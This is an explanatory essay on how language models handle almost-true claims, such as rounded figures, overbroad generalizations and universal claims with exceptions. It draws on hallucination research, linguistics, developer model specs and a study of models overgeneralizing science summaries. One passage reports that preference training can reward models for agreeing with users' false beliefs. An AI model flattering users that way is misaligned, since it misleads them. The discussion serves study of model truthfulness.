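# How language models should handle claims that are almost true but technically false

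## Three kinds of almost-true claim

A language model is a computer program that writes text, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and many people now bring their factual questions to one. The answers contain plenty of sentences that are neither quite right nor simply wrong:

- Medieval women could not own property.
- Light travels at 300,000 km per second.
- Every US president has lived in the White House.

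Each of these is a near-miss, a claim that is close to the truth but false on a strict reading. People make such claims too, in textbooks and in conversation, often without harm. But a reader who does not know the subject cannot tell which part is inexact, and anyone who grades a model's answers has to decide whether to accept a near-miss.

### How each sentence fails

"Medieval women could not own property" is too broad in scope, meaning the people, places, times or cases that a claim covers. Single women and widows in medieval England bought and sold land, and University of Nottingham's *Property Ownership* reproduces some of their deeds. In March 1388 Maud Brewes of Sussex transferred five shops and a garden in the London parish of St Clement Danes to a cloth-worker and his wife. In 1380 a Nottinghamshire widow named Joanna gave most of her land to a man she trusted in return for board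 and lodging for the rest of her life.

A similar claim about wives is true. Under coverture, a doctrine of English common law, a husband became his wife's legal guardian and she could own nothing separately while the marriage lasted. Beattie (2019), in *Married Women's Property*, dates the doctrine to roughly the thirteenth century, so the rule applied only to married women under English common law in the later Middle Ages. Practice was less strict than the rule. Beattie found that married women made 37 of the 257 wills in a register from the diocese of Ely for 1449–60, and concludes that some wives had a clear sense of what they owned, which neither their husbands nor the courts disputed.

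Someone might argue that the sentence isn't about all women because it is a generic, a general statement with no quantifier, like "statins reduce heart attacks". A generic leaves open how many cases it covers. But if the sentence means "most women", its truth depends on how many women were wives at a given time, which the writer has probably not looked up.

The sentence about light has the wrong number. *SI unit*, from BIPM, the international bureau that maintains the metric system, defines the metre by fixing the speed of light in vacuum at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. The round figure of 300,000 km per second is too high by 207.542 km per second, or 0.07%. Measurement error can't explain the difference, because the value is exact by definition. Whether 0.07% matters depends on the tolerance, the amount of error at which a claim still counts as correct for a given purpose. The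 sentence also omits the words "in vacuum". Light moves about a quarter more slowly through water, so leaving out the condition can cause a much larger error than rounding does.

The claim that every U.S. president has lived in the White House is false because of one exception, George Washington. Staff of the George W. Bush White House recount that Washington oversaw the construction but never lived in the building, and that John and Abigail Adams moved in as its first residents in 1800. A caveat, which states an exception, a condition or a limit, would fix the claim, and it can be very short. HowStuffWorks' *Does the U.S. President Have to Live in the White House?* uses "every president but one". Rewording still takes some care. "Every president since Adams has lived there throughout his term" would also be almost true but false, because Harry Truman spent much of his presidency across the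 road at Blair House while builders gutted the White House interior.

A related term, overstatement, means a claim that is stronger, broader or more exact than the evidence for it. The sentences about women and presidents are both overstatements. The sentence about light is an overstatement only if the reader takes all the zeros for measured digits. An overstatement can also be true, as when someone correctly guesses a stranger's birthday with little evidence.

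### What a near-miss is not

Researchers call most false statements by language models "hallucinations", a term that covers faults with little in common. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT correctly named Carnegie Mellon University but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. The actual dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001.

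It helps to split that answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. The title is invented, the university is right, and the year is off by one. Only the year resembles a near-miss, so one short answer can contain a near-miss, a fabrication, and a true claim. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, separates facts that the record contradicts from facts that a model has fabricated. A near-miss belongs with the contradicted facts. Someone who looks up the presidents will find the correction, Washington, but an invented title contains nothing true to keep.

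Made-up references have become rarer, and the newest models almost never produced them in a Stanford test described in a Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026). The team took 50 well-known quirks of language models and tried the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Subtler errors are harder to catch. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) had a model look for passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported, then had another model sort the passages it missed entirely. Most of these were annotator mistakes. The largest group of real misses, about 14% of all the passages sorted, was overgeneralization, which changes a claim's strength, scope or certainty without inventing a fact. The percentage is approximate because a model did the sorting.

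A true statement can also mislead by what it leaves out, which is a different kind of fault. Suppose a child asks whether Washington lived in the White House and gets the reply "Washington oversaw its construction." The reply is true, but the child will probably conclude that he lived there. Checking each atomic claim would not catch the problem, because the reply only omits the fact that he never did. *HAD* classifies the omission of key details as a factual error, alongside confused dates and names. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect readers, but it blurs a practical difference, since fixing a near-miss means changing what the statement says, while fixing a misleading truth means adding what it omits.

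Then there are claims whose truth nobody knows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) defines an unverifiable sentence as one that neither the reference text nor an internet search can confirm or deny, often because it concerns something private. In the medieval deeds, for example, Matilda de Nevill leased out her land at Skegby some time between about 1275 and 1300, and the Nottingham page describes her as "probably a widow" at the time. A flat statement that she was a widow might be true, but it would be flawed because the evidence does not settle the matter, whereas the evidence about Washington does.

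*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) also treats claims that overstate scope, exclusivity or certainty as a separate failure from claims that nobody can verify. The paper adds that overclaims are usually not worth checking because they overclaim. That may be true of vague boasts in scientific prose, but a reader can check each of the three sentences here in a minute or two.

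### Inexact and unsure

Inexactness is a gap between a claim and the facts, while uncertainty is the speaker's state of mind, and either can occur without the other. A physics teacher who gives the speed of light as "300,000 km per second" is inexact, but she may know all nine digits by heart and have no doubt about them. A pupil who half remembers the figure and writes "299,792.458, I think" is unsure but has it exactly right.

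The three kinds of claim need different corrections. A hedge, such as "probably", signals how sure the speaker is, but adding one does not correct an almost-true claim. "Medieval women probably could not own property" is still too broad, and it now suggests that historians are in doubt. "Every US president has probably lived in the White House" is worse, because the answer is a matter of record.

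Words like "about" and "most" change the claim itself rather than hedge it. "Light travels at about 300,000 km per second" is a coarser restatement, a less specific version of a claim and so more likely to be true. Specificity is how much detail a claim gives; "14 March 1879" is more specific than "1879". Coarser restatements are easily confused with hedges because both can help a speaker who is unsure. A speaker who remembers the year of a birth but is unsure of the day can drop the day, or keep it and hedge it. She can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", but that leaves out the year she remembers.

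The measures that researchers apply to models mostly concern confidence. The most common is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that calibration guarantees little about any single answer. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone identify the wrong answers. They ask instead for faithful uncertainty, where the model hedges each answer in line with its own uncertainty about that answer. This uncertainty shows in the model's tendency to give conflicting answers when someone repeats the question.

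Near-misses fit badly into both ideas. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, of which 70 are strictly correct, 20 are near-misses and 10 are plainly wrong. For the same answers, the model is perfectly calibrated if near-misses count as correct, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if they count as wrong.

Faithful uncertainty has a different gap because it doesn't flag confident errors. If a model always answers that every US president lived in the White House, it is confident, so a faithful answer carries no hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will remove them. That seems right for the short factual questions they have in mind, but it looks too narrow for near-misses. A model may well name John Adams when asked which president first lived in the White House, then fail to use that fact an hour later and write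 that every president lived there.

### Where models pick up the habit

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that none of this text is labeled true or false. The model learns whatever has a pattern. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model produces plausible dates. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

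That explains invented dates well, but near-misses less well. The figure "300,000 km per second" is common in the training text, unlike a rare fact with no pattern, so a program that predicts text accurately will reproduce it. Careful sources also contain near-misses. The Nottingham page describes a medieval woman's land as passing automatically to her husband on marriage, without giving a date for when that rule began. Kalai and colleagues mention that training text contains "half-truths" and that models copy errors from it, but their mathematics sorts every output into valid or erroneous. They acknowledge that it ignores the size of an error, so a speed that is off by 0.07% counts the same as a birthday that is off by five months.

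After this first stage, people or other models score sample answers, and developers adjust the model to increase that score, called the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that they also prefer answers that agree with them. Training on these preferences can reward a model for agreeing with a user who wrongly believes that medieval women owned nothing.

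Developers compare the finished models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule; Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens them to standardized tests. A grader, which may be a person or a model, scores each answer for correctness or quality. Kalai and colleagues went through ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help. OpenAI gives the results of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

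| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. Some newer tests score answers differently. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, and counts partial answers separately from incorrect ones.

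Right-or-wrong grading penalizes coarser restatements. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question of when it is. A grader that requires a day and a month will give that answer no credit, while a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of full credit. A near-miss requires a judgment from the grader. If the answer key gives the speed of light as 299,792.458 km/s and the model writes 300,000, either mark is defensible, and a model in training will learn from whichever one it gets.

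The work has to begin with a standard for which inaccuracies would matter to the reader. Without one, nobody can tell an error from an acceptable simplification. With the standard set, a writer can repair each kind of claim in its own way, by narrowing the generalization, choosing how exact the figure should be, or deciding whether to name the exception. Wording the uncertainty comes after that, because a hedge on a badly scoped claim only hides the problem. Graders need the same standard to mark almost-true claims consistently. Training comes last, since a model will learn whatever looseness or pedantry the graders reward.

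## Deciding whether an inaccuracy matters

The simplest standard is to count every false sentence as an error, however small the inaccuracy. The sentences about medieval women, light and presidents would all fail. The alternative is to judge a sentence by what the reader needs it for. A speed of light of 300,000 km per second is fine for a child who wants to know why lightning comes before thunder, but wrong for a programmer working on a satellite receiver, where it would put a GPS satellite about 14 km too far away. Judging by purpose is closer to how people talk, but it requires information about the purpose that a language model often lacks.

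### The case for strictness

The people who most need an answer are the least able to notice a small error in it. For example, someone who knew that George Washington never lived in the White House probably wouldn't have asked about the building.

Small errors also add up. If each sentence in an answer has a 95% chance of being strictly true, and the errors are independent, a twenty-sentence answer has only about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no falsehoods.

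The harm an inaccuracy does depends on how the reader uses it. Rounding errors stay small in most calculations. A distance calculated using 300,000 km per second for the speed of light is off by the same 0.07% as the speed, and a formula that squares the speed only doubles the error. A universal claim with an exception is riskier because a valid inference from it can produce a false conclusion. "Every US president has lived in the White House" is true of more than forty people, but it implies that George Washington lived there, which he didn't.

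In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues (2021) call a system broadly truthful if it meets almost all the criteria that people might set for a truthful system. They think a good first step is the narrower goal of having systems avoid stating falsehoods. Evaluators don't have a complete list of truths to check against, so in practice they can only identify suspected falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would penalize one only if it is negligent, meaning that the system could feasibly have recognized the statement as unacceptably likely to be false.

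The exemption covers a model that repeats a mistake found in every source it could have consulted. It rarely covers near-misses, because the model could usually have found the correction and may already know it, as with John Adams and the White House. Giving the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second is an even clearer case of negligence, since the model can probably recite the exact nine-digit figure in metres per second, unless the evaluator reads "300,000" as "about 300,000". So evaluators who apply this standard still have to decide how to interpret loose wording.

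A strict standard with no exemptions also doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The speed of light is exactly 299,792.458 km per second, so a strict grader has to mark 299,792 as false, just like 300,000. Other quantities, such as the population of Paraguay, have no figure that stays exact for long. Adding "about" to an approximate figure can make the claim true, but only by allowing some error, and the strict standard doesn't specify how much.

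### How loose speech works

People speak loosely all day and seldom mislead each other by it. Linguists and philosophers have tried to explain why.

In *Pragmatic Halos* (1999), the linguist Peter Lasersohn argues that "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false if she arrived a few seconds after three, but close enough to the truth for most conversations. In his account, each expression has a halo around its literal meaning, a set of alternatives that differ from that meaning only in ways that don't matter in the conversation. The halo of "three o'clock" might extend several minutes either way at a dinner party but less than a second in the log of a rocket launch.

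Some words shrink the halo, leaving less room for inaccuracy. "Exactly" obviously does this, but so does "all". If one person in town is awake, "the townspeople are asleep" is more acceptable than "all the townspeople are asleep". This counts against the sentence about presidents, because readers who see "every" don't expect exceptions.

On Lasersohn's account, almost every report of a clock time is false, because nobody arrives at an instant with no duration, yet most hearers would call many of these reports true. A more practical problem for a grader is that Lasersohn takes as given which differences people can ignore in a conversation, which is what the grader wants to find out.

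Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue in *Truthfulness and Relevance* (2002) that hearers expect relevance, meaning conclusions worth the effort of reaching them, rather than literal truth. In one of their examples, Marie lives in Issy-les-Moulineaux, just outside the Paris city limits, and tells someone at a party abroad that she lives in Paris. He correctly concludes that she leads a big-city life and knows Paris well. At a meeting about a Paris city election, the same words would mislead, because her listeners would conclude that she can vote in it.

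In a study published in 2002 by Jean-Baptiste van der Henst, Laure Carles and Sperber, researchers asked strangers for the time. Most people with analogue watches rounded to the nearest five minutes. So did more than half of those with digital watches, even though reading out the exact time would have taken less effort. People rounded much less often when the person asking first said that his own watch had gone wrong. They seem to have guessed that he wanted to reset it and needed a more accurate answer.

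Relevance is hard to measure, so Sperber and Wilson's theory is better at explaining successful loose talk than at predicting it. The theory also has some trouble if the man at the party later sees Marie's address and says, "So you don't actually live in Paris." She would have to admit that he is right, which suggests that literal truth still matters somewhat. But their example suggests a method for graders. A grader can list the conclusions a reader will draw and check those as well as the sentence. The inaccuracy in "medieval women could not own property" matters because a reader will falsely conclude that a widow could not sell her house.

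Manuel Križ (2016) studied sentences that tolerate exceptions, such as "the professors smiled". On his account, this sentence is true if all of them smiled, false if none did, and neither true nor false if only some did. Part of the evidence is that "the professors didn't smile" suggests that hardly any did. If the original sentence simply meant that all of them smiled, its negation would be true even if only one professor didn't smile.

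"The professors smiled" has in-between cases, where some but not all of them smiled. Speakers can still use the sentence in these cases if the exceptions make no difference to the question at hand. Suppose nine out of ten professors smiled after a student's talk. "The professors smiled" is a good answer to whether the talk went well, but a bad answer to whether she will pass if the tenth professor is her examiner. "All the professors smiled" has no in-between cases, so it is false whichever question was asked.

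Not everyone accepts that a sentence like "The professors smiled" can be neither true nor false. Moshe Bar-Lev argued in 2021 that its basic meaning is only that some of the professors smiled, and that hearers strengthen this to "all" where the context calls for it. If nine of ten professors smiled, the sentence is literally true for Bar-Lev, neither true nor false for Križ, and false for Lasersohn. All three would still let a speaker say it in the same sort of situation, so graders can decide whether a sentence will mislead without first settling whether it is literally true.

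In *True Enough*, the title of both a 2004 article and a 2017 book, the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that falsehoods are part of how scientists understand the world. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract each other. No such gas exists, but the law explains the behaviour of real gases well at moderate pressures. Elgin calls such a claim a felicitous falsehood, and counts it as true enough when its distance from the truth makes no difference to the purpose it is used for.

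Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa replied in 2019 that such falsehoods are merely convenient. In their view, the physicist's understanding is of something true, for example that the size of the molecules has little effect at low pressure. The reply seems at least partly right. A physicist knows where the gas law breaks down and stops using it when the gas is about to condense, but a pupil who has learned only the formula will keep using it. The physicist can use the nearly true law safely because of other knowledge, which people who ask a language model factual questions often lack.

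### Readers the speaker can't see

Someone answering a question at a party knows that the setting is casual. A language model asked "How fast does light travel?" may know nothing about the person asking, who could be a pupil, a novelist, or an engineer about to paste the number into a program. Someone may also copy the answer into a report, whose readers won't see the casual question that made a rough answer reasonable.

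It is tempting to conclude that a speaker with millions of readers has to be stricter than one with a single listener. The number of readers can't be the reason, though, as a little algebra shows. Let p be the share of readers for whom the exact version would change something, h the average cost to each of them of getting the loose version instead, and c the cost to every reader of reading the exact version. Exactness is worth it when

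p × h > c.

Suppose the exact version of a claim takes ten extra words, or about 2.5 seconds of reading, and one reader in a thousand needs it. Then it is worth including if the loose version would waste more than 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, of that reader's time. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of readers, because the total reading time added and the total time saved both grow in proportion to it.

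A model usually has less information about p and h than a human speaker does. A friend can usually tell whether you need the exact figure, but a model has to answer for a mixture of people, and a few who stand to lose a great deal can outweigh a large majority who don't care. A model's mistake is also less likely to be noticed, because people who have all read the same inaccurate claim agree with one another, whereas people who make separate mistakes contradict one another, which prompts someone to check.

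Evans and colleagues expect that similarly high standards would be useful when AI systems communicate with each other. Near-misses are a good reason to agree, because a person who sees "300,000" will often guess that somebody rounded it, but a program that takes the number as input will normally use it as is.

Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can state what it has assumed and let the reader object. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, has an example about place names. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. The same approach works when the model doesn't know how much precision the user needs. If asked for the speed of light, it can answer, "About 300,000 km per second; I can give you the exact value if you're calculating with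 it." The offer takes a few seconds to read and lets an engineer who needs the exact value ask for it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI seems to take the strict view of accuracy. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells the model to make sure all its factual claims about the world are correct, except where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, such as in fiction and role-play. If the model isn't confident, it should look the matter up, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, and leave out any uncertain detail the answer doesn't need.

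The sample answers in the same document are looser than the rule:

- A user asks for an opinion on a definition of the Electoral College as people "representing the states of the US" who vote for president and vice president. The approved reply calls the definition accurate. The District of Columbia also has three electors, and it isn't a state.
- A user asks how many species of megafauna, or large animals, died out in the last ice age. OpenAI approves "over 100" and "100-150" and rejects 127 as too exact. Both approved answers also put the end of the ice age at around 10,000 years ago, while geologists put it at about 11,700.
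- A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer is "approximately 6,972,807", although OpenAI elsewhere tells the model to use round numbers for quantities it is unsure of.

These inaccuracies are minor. The definition of the Electoral College is good enough for most purposes, and the approved reply recommends it for "a quick explanation". But they suggest that whoever wrote the examples sensibly tolerated small inaccuracies without saying so, and a grader who followed the written rule to the letter would have to fail answers that OpenAI approves.

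The rules on uncertainty come closer to judging by purpose. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does. It should be more explicit the less sure it is and the more a wrong answer could cost the user. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
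4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking has no separate place for a claim that is almost true. A grader has to put "Every US president has lived in the White House" either at the top, as right, or at the bottom, as wrong. The ranking also gives the model a poor reason to hedge, because adding "probably" to a wrong sentence moves it up one place without making it more accurate.

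The two sets of rules also differ in force. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, which the context of a conversation can implicitly override. The rule on factual errors has a higher status, and only an explicit instruction can override it. Read literally, the rules can allow a model to drop a hedge because a question is chatty, but not to round off a fact for that reason. If Sperber and Wilson are right, ordinary conversation works almost the other way round.

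OpenAI has revised its Model Spec often. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in May 2024, already listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), counts eight versions up to 29 October 2026. The August 2026 version clarified what a model should do with false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This is relevant because the almost-true claim is often in the user's question, as when someone asks why every president has chosen to live in the White House.

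The October 2026 version groups the rules under five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes following the social and professional norms of the situation. This could give purpose a larger role, since surveyors and tour guides have different norms for accuracy. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The same is true of the October 2025 version's main example of a factual error, where the model says Australia's capital is Sydney.

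In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should not tell even white lies, and it should avoid creating false impressions, whether through outright falsehoods, technically true statements or selective emphasis.

These standards handle misleading truths well, but it is unclear how they apply to near-misses. A model that has never connected Washington with the claim about presidents can assert it sincerely and still mislead people. If a model knows the exact speed of light and writes 300,000 km per second, it has strictly asserted something it believes to be false, but a reader who takes the figure as round gets no false impression. Anthropic offers a useful exercise that is close to estimating p and h, though it is mainly meant for requests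 that might be harmful. The model imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asks which way of responding would be best overall.

Both companies prohibit deception and want a model's confidence to match what it knows. Neither says how large an inaccuracy is acceptable, or whose purpose should determine that when the model can't tell who is reading. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 version, says that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't address, which for now include near-misses. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, also call the Model Spec "a north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to, so the written rules don't necessarily describe what models do now.

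### Four questions to ask about a near-miss

The arguments about loose speech suggest a test that a writer or grader can apply to a single sentence:

1. What will the reader take the sentence to mean?
2. Would the exact version change what they conclude or do?
3. Can they tell that the sentence is loose?
4. What does exactness cost?

The first question comes first because it can settle the matter. If readers take "300,000" to mean "about 300,000", they have understood something true. The second extends OpenAI's rule of thumb about uncertainty to inexactness. It includes conclusions as well as actions because people pass on what they have read. The third separates inexactness that readers can allow for from inexactness they would not expect. An engineer who sees a round number can look up the exact figure, but readers won't look up an exception they have no reason to suspect. The fourth covers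 the reader's time and attention, and the risk that extra detail obscures the answer.

If the exact version would make a difference to the reader, and the reader can't tell that the sentence is only approximate, the model should correct it unless doing so would make the text much longer or harder to read. If the reader can tell, the correction is worth making only when it adds little length or difficulty. If the exact version would make no difference to the reader, the sentence can stand, though the model should still prefer the exact version when it is just as short.

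Here is the test applied to each of the three sentences, first in a casual setting and then in one with more at stake:

| Sentence | Reader | Would the exact version change anything? | Can they see the looseness? | Cost of exactness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval women could not own property | Viewer of a television drama | Yes, their view of the plot | No | A few words | Correct it |
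| Medieval women could not own property | Volunteer sorting genuine deeds from forgeries | Yes, they may reject a genuine deed | No | A few words, and some research | Correct it |
| Light travels at 300,000 km per second | Child asking about lightning | No | Partly | Distracting digits | Leave it |
| Light travels at 300,000 km per second | Engineer timing signals in a fibre cable | Yes, the delay | The rounding, but not the missing "in vacuum" | A few words | Correct it |
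| Every US president has lived in the White House | Tourist at the gates | Hardly | No | Two or three words | Correct it if writing, accept it if grading |
| Every US president has lived in the White House | Writer of a television quiz | Yes, the answer to a question | No | Two or three words | Correct it |

The sentence about women is too inaccurate even for the casual setting. A viewer who believes it will think the scriptwriters blundered when a widow in the drama sells her land. The volunteer could do real damage by treating a deed in a woman's name as evidence of forgery. The sentence is also a generic, so the writer can't count on readers to allow for exceptions.

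Suppose a model tells an engineer who is estimating the delay on a 6,000 km fibre-optic cable that light travels at 300,000 km per second. The engineer would expect a signal to take 20 milliseconds, but it would take about 29, because light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in a vacuum. The serious error is omitting the condition "in a vacuum", and nothing in the sentence shows that a condition is missing. The rounding is apparent from the zeros and makes almost no difference here. Giving all nine digits would make the answer look more careful but leave the serious error in place.

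The tourist is the hardest case to decide. Nothing the tourist does will depend on Washington, but a writer should still make the correction, mainly because it takes so little effort. A grader, however, has to decide whether a sentence that already exists should fail. Failing it would treat an exception that doesn't affect this reader as seriously as a wrong capital city. It would be fairer to record the slip and pass the answer, unless the user had asked whether there were any exceptions.

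Most of the results are corrections, mainly because these three sentences are easy to fix. The test doesn't always require precision. If the exact version took a paragraph on the history of English property law, the television viewer would be better off with a less specific sentence. Graders can also reach different results, because the second question depends on which reader they have in mind. If one grader pictures the tourist and another pictures the quiz writer, they will disagree about the same sentence, and both will be right. Whoever writes the grading instructions can prevent much of this by specifying the reader and what they will use the answer for.

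## Generalizations about history and research

The sentence "Medieval women could not own property" needed correcting even for someone watching a television drama. Fixing it takes more than an extra word, because the writer has to find out which women the rule applied to, where, and when. Historians usually state these limits, and medical researchers say which patients they studied, but other people and programs tend to drop the limits when they pass the findings on. Researchers have measured how often language models do this with medical findings, but there is much less evidence for history.

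### How a claim outgrows its evidence

A few small edits account for most of the problem:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The quantifier disappears | Most of the patients slept better | The patients slept better |
| The place, period or population disappears | Wives in England around 1400 needed their husbands' consent to make a will | Medieval women needed consent to make a will |
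| The past tense becomes the present | The drug lowered blood pressure | The drug lowers blood pressure |
| A finding becomes advice | People who ate more fish had fewer heart attacks | People should eat more fish |

One rewrite can make several of these changes at once. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) cite a trial that found a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary leaves out the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and it adds "safe", although the conclusion it summarized doesn't mention safety.

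Dulaglutide may well be safe, but the summary is still an overstatement. Readers can recover some of this lost information more easily than the rest. Someone who reads that a drug "lowers" blood pressure may guess that the claim comes from a trial, but can't guess that everyone in the trial was over 60.

Models sometimes leave out who was studied even when that is the main point of the research. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) had three models summarize the studies behind each of 44 medical reviews, which were about children, adults or older adults. They checked how many of the published review's descriptions of age appeared in the model's summary. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, left out 8% of these descriptions for older adults, 16% for children and 19% for adults. Telling the model which age group the studies covered slightly reduced omissions for children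 but doubled them to 38% for adults. Not every omission makes a claim too broad, since a summary can leave out the patients' average age and still say that they were old.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee ran a much larger test, using 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Half the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Ten models, the newest from early 2025, wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles.

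Two researchers then checked whether each text's account of its results contained a generic, a claim in the present tense, or a recommendation. They coded texts with any of these as "generalized" and the rest as "restricted". A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them independently. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The coders had no separate category for claims that left out a place, period or population, though that omission is the main fault in the sentence about medieval women. They also did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

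Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. For all but one of the models, the summaries of those abstracts contained one more often:

| Model | Generalized, plain request | Generalized, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
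| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee got this range by subtracting the 20% of originals that were already generalized. The low end is DeepSeek with the plain request (46 − 20), and the high end is Llama 3.3 when asked to avoid inaccuracies (93 − 20).

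Most models generalized more when asked for accuracy, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Across all the summaries of abstracts, the instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction doesn't mention scope, and few people would call a change of tense an inaccuracy. Another prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference.

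Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, mattered more. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Programmers can usually change this setting, but most people who use a chatbot through its website can't.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarizing science. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker than that advice implies, because the model increased the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40, a difference that only just missed statistical significance.

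To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same 100 articles. The paper describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

That description is itself too strong. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean something happens 4.85 times as often. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, for example, the same ratio would put the models at about 76%, less than twice the experts' rate. The paper also gives a figure of 39 times for Llama 3.3, but the table shows 89 generalized summaries against 20 generalized abstracts, or about four and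 a half times as many.

Reports of the study broadened its findings further. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the coders had only looked for broader wording. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with experts covered only 600 of the models' summaries, and Llama wrote none of them.

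### Whether a summary may simplify

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch questions whether the models were doing something wrong. People read summaries to find out what a study means, Grawitch argues, so a summary should be allowed to go a little beyond the original wording. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts that scientists write, but the same scientists generalize freely when they discuss their results later in the paper. On this view, the study measured a difference between two kinds of writing and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

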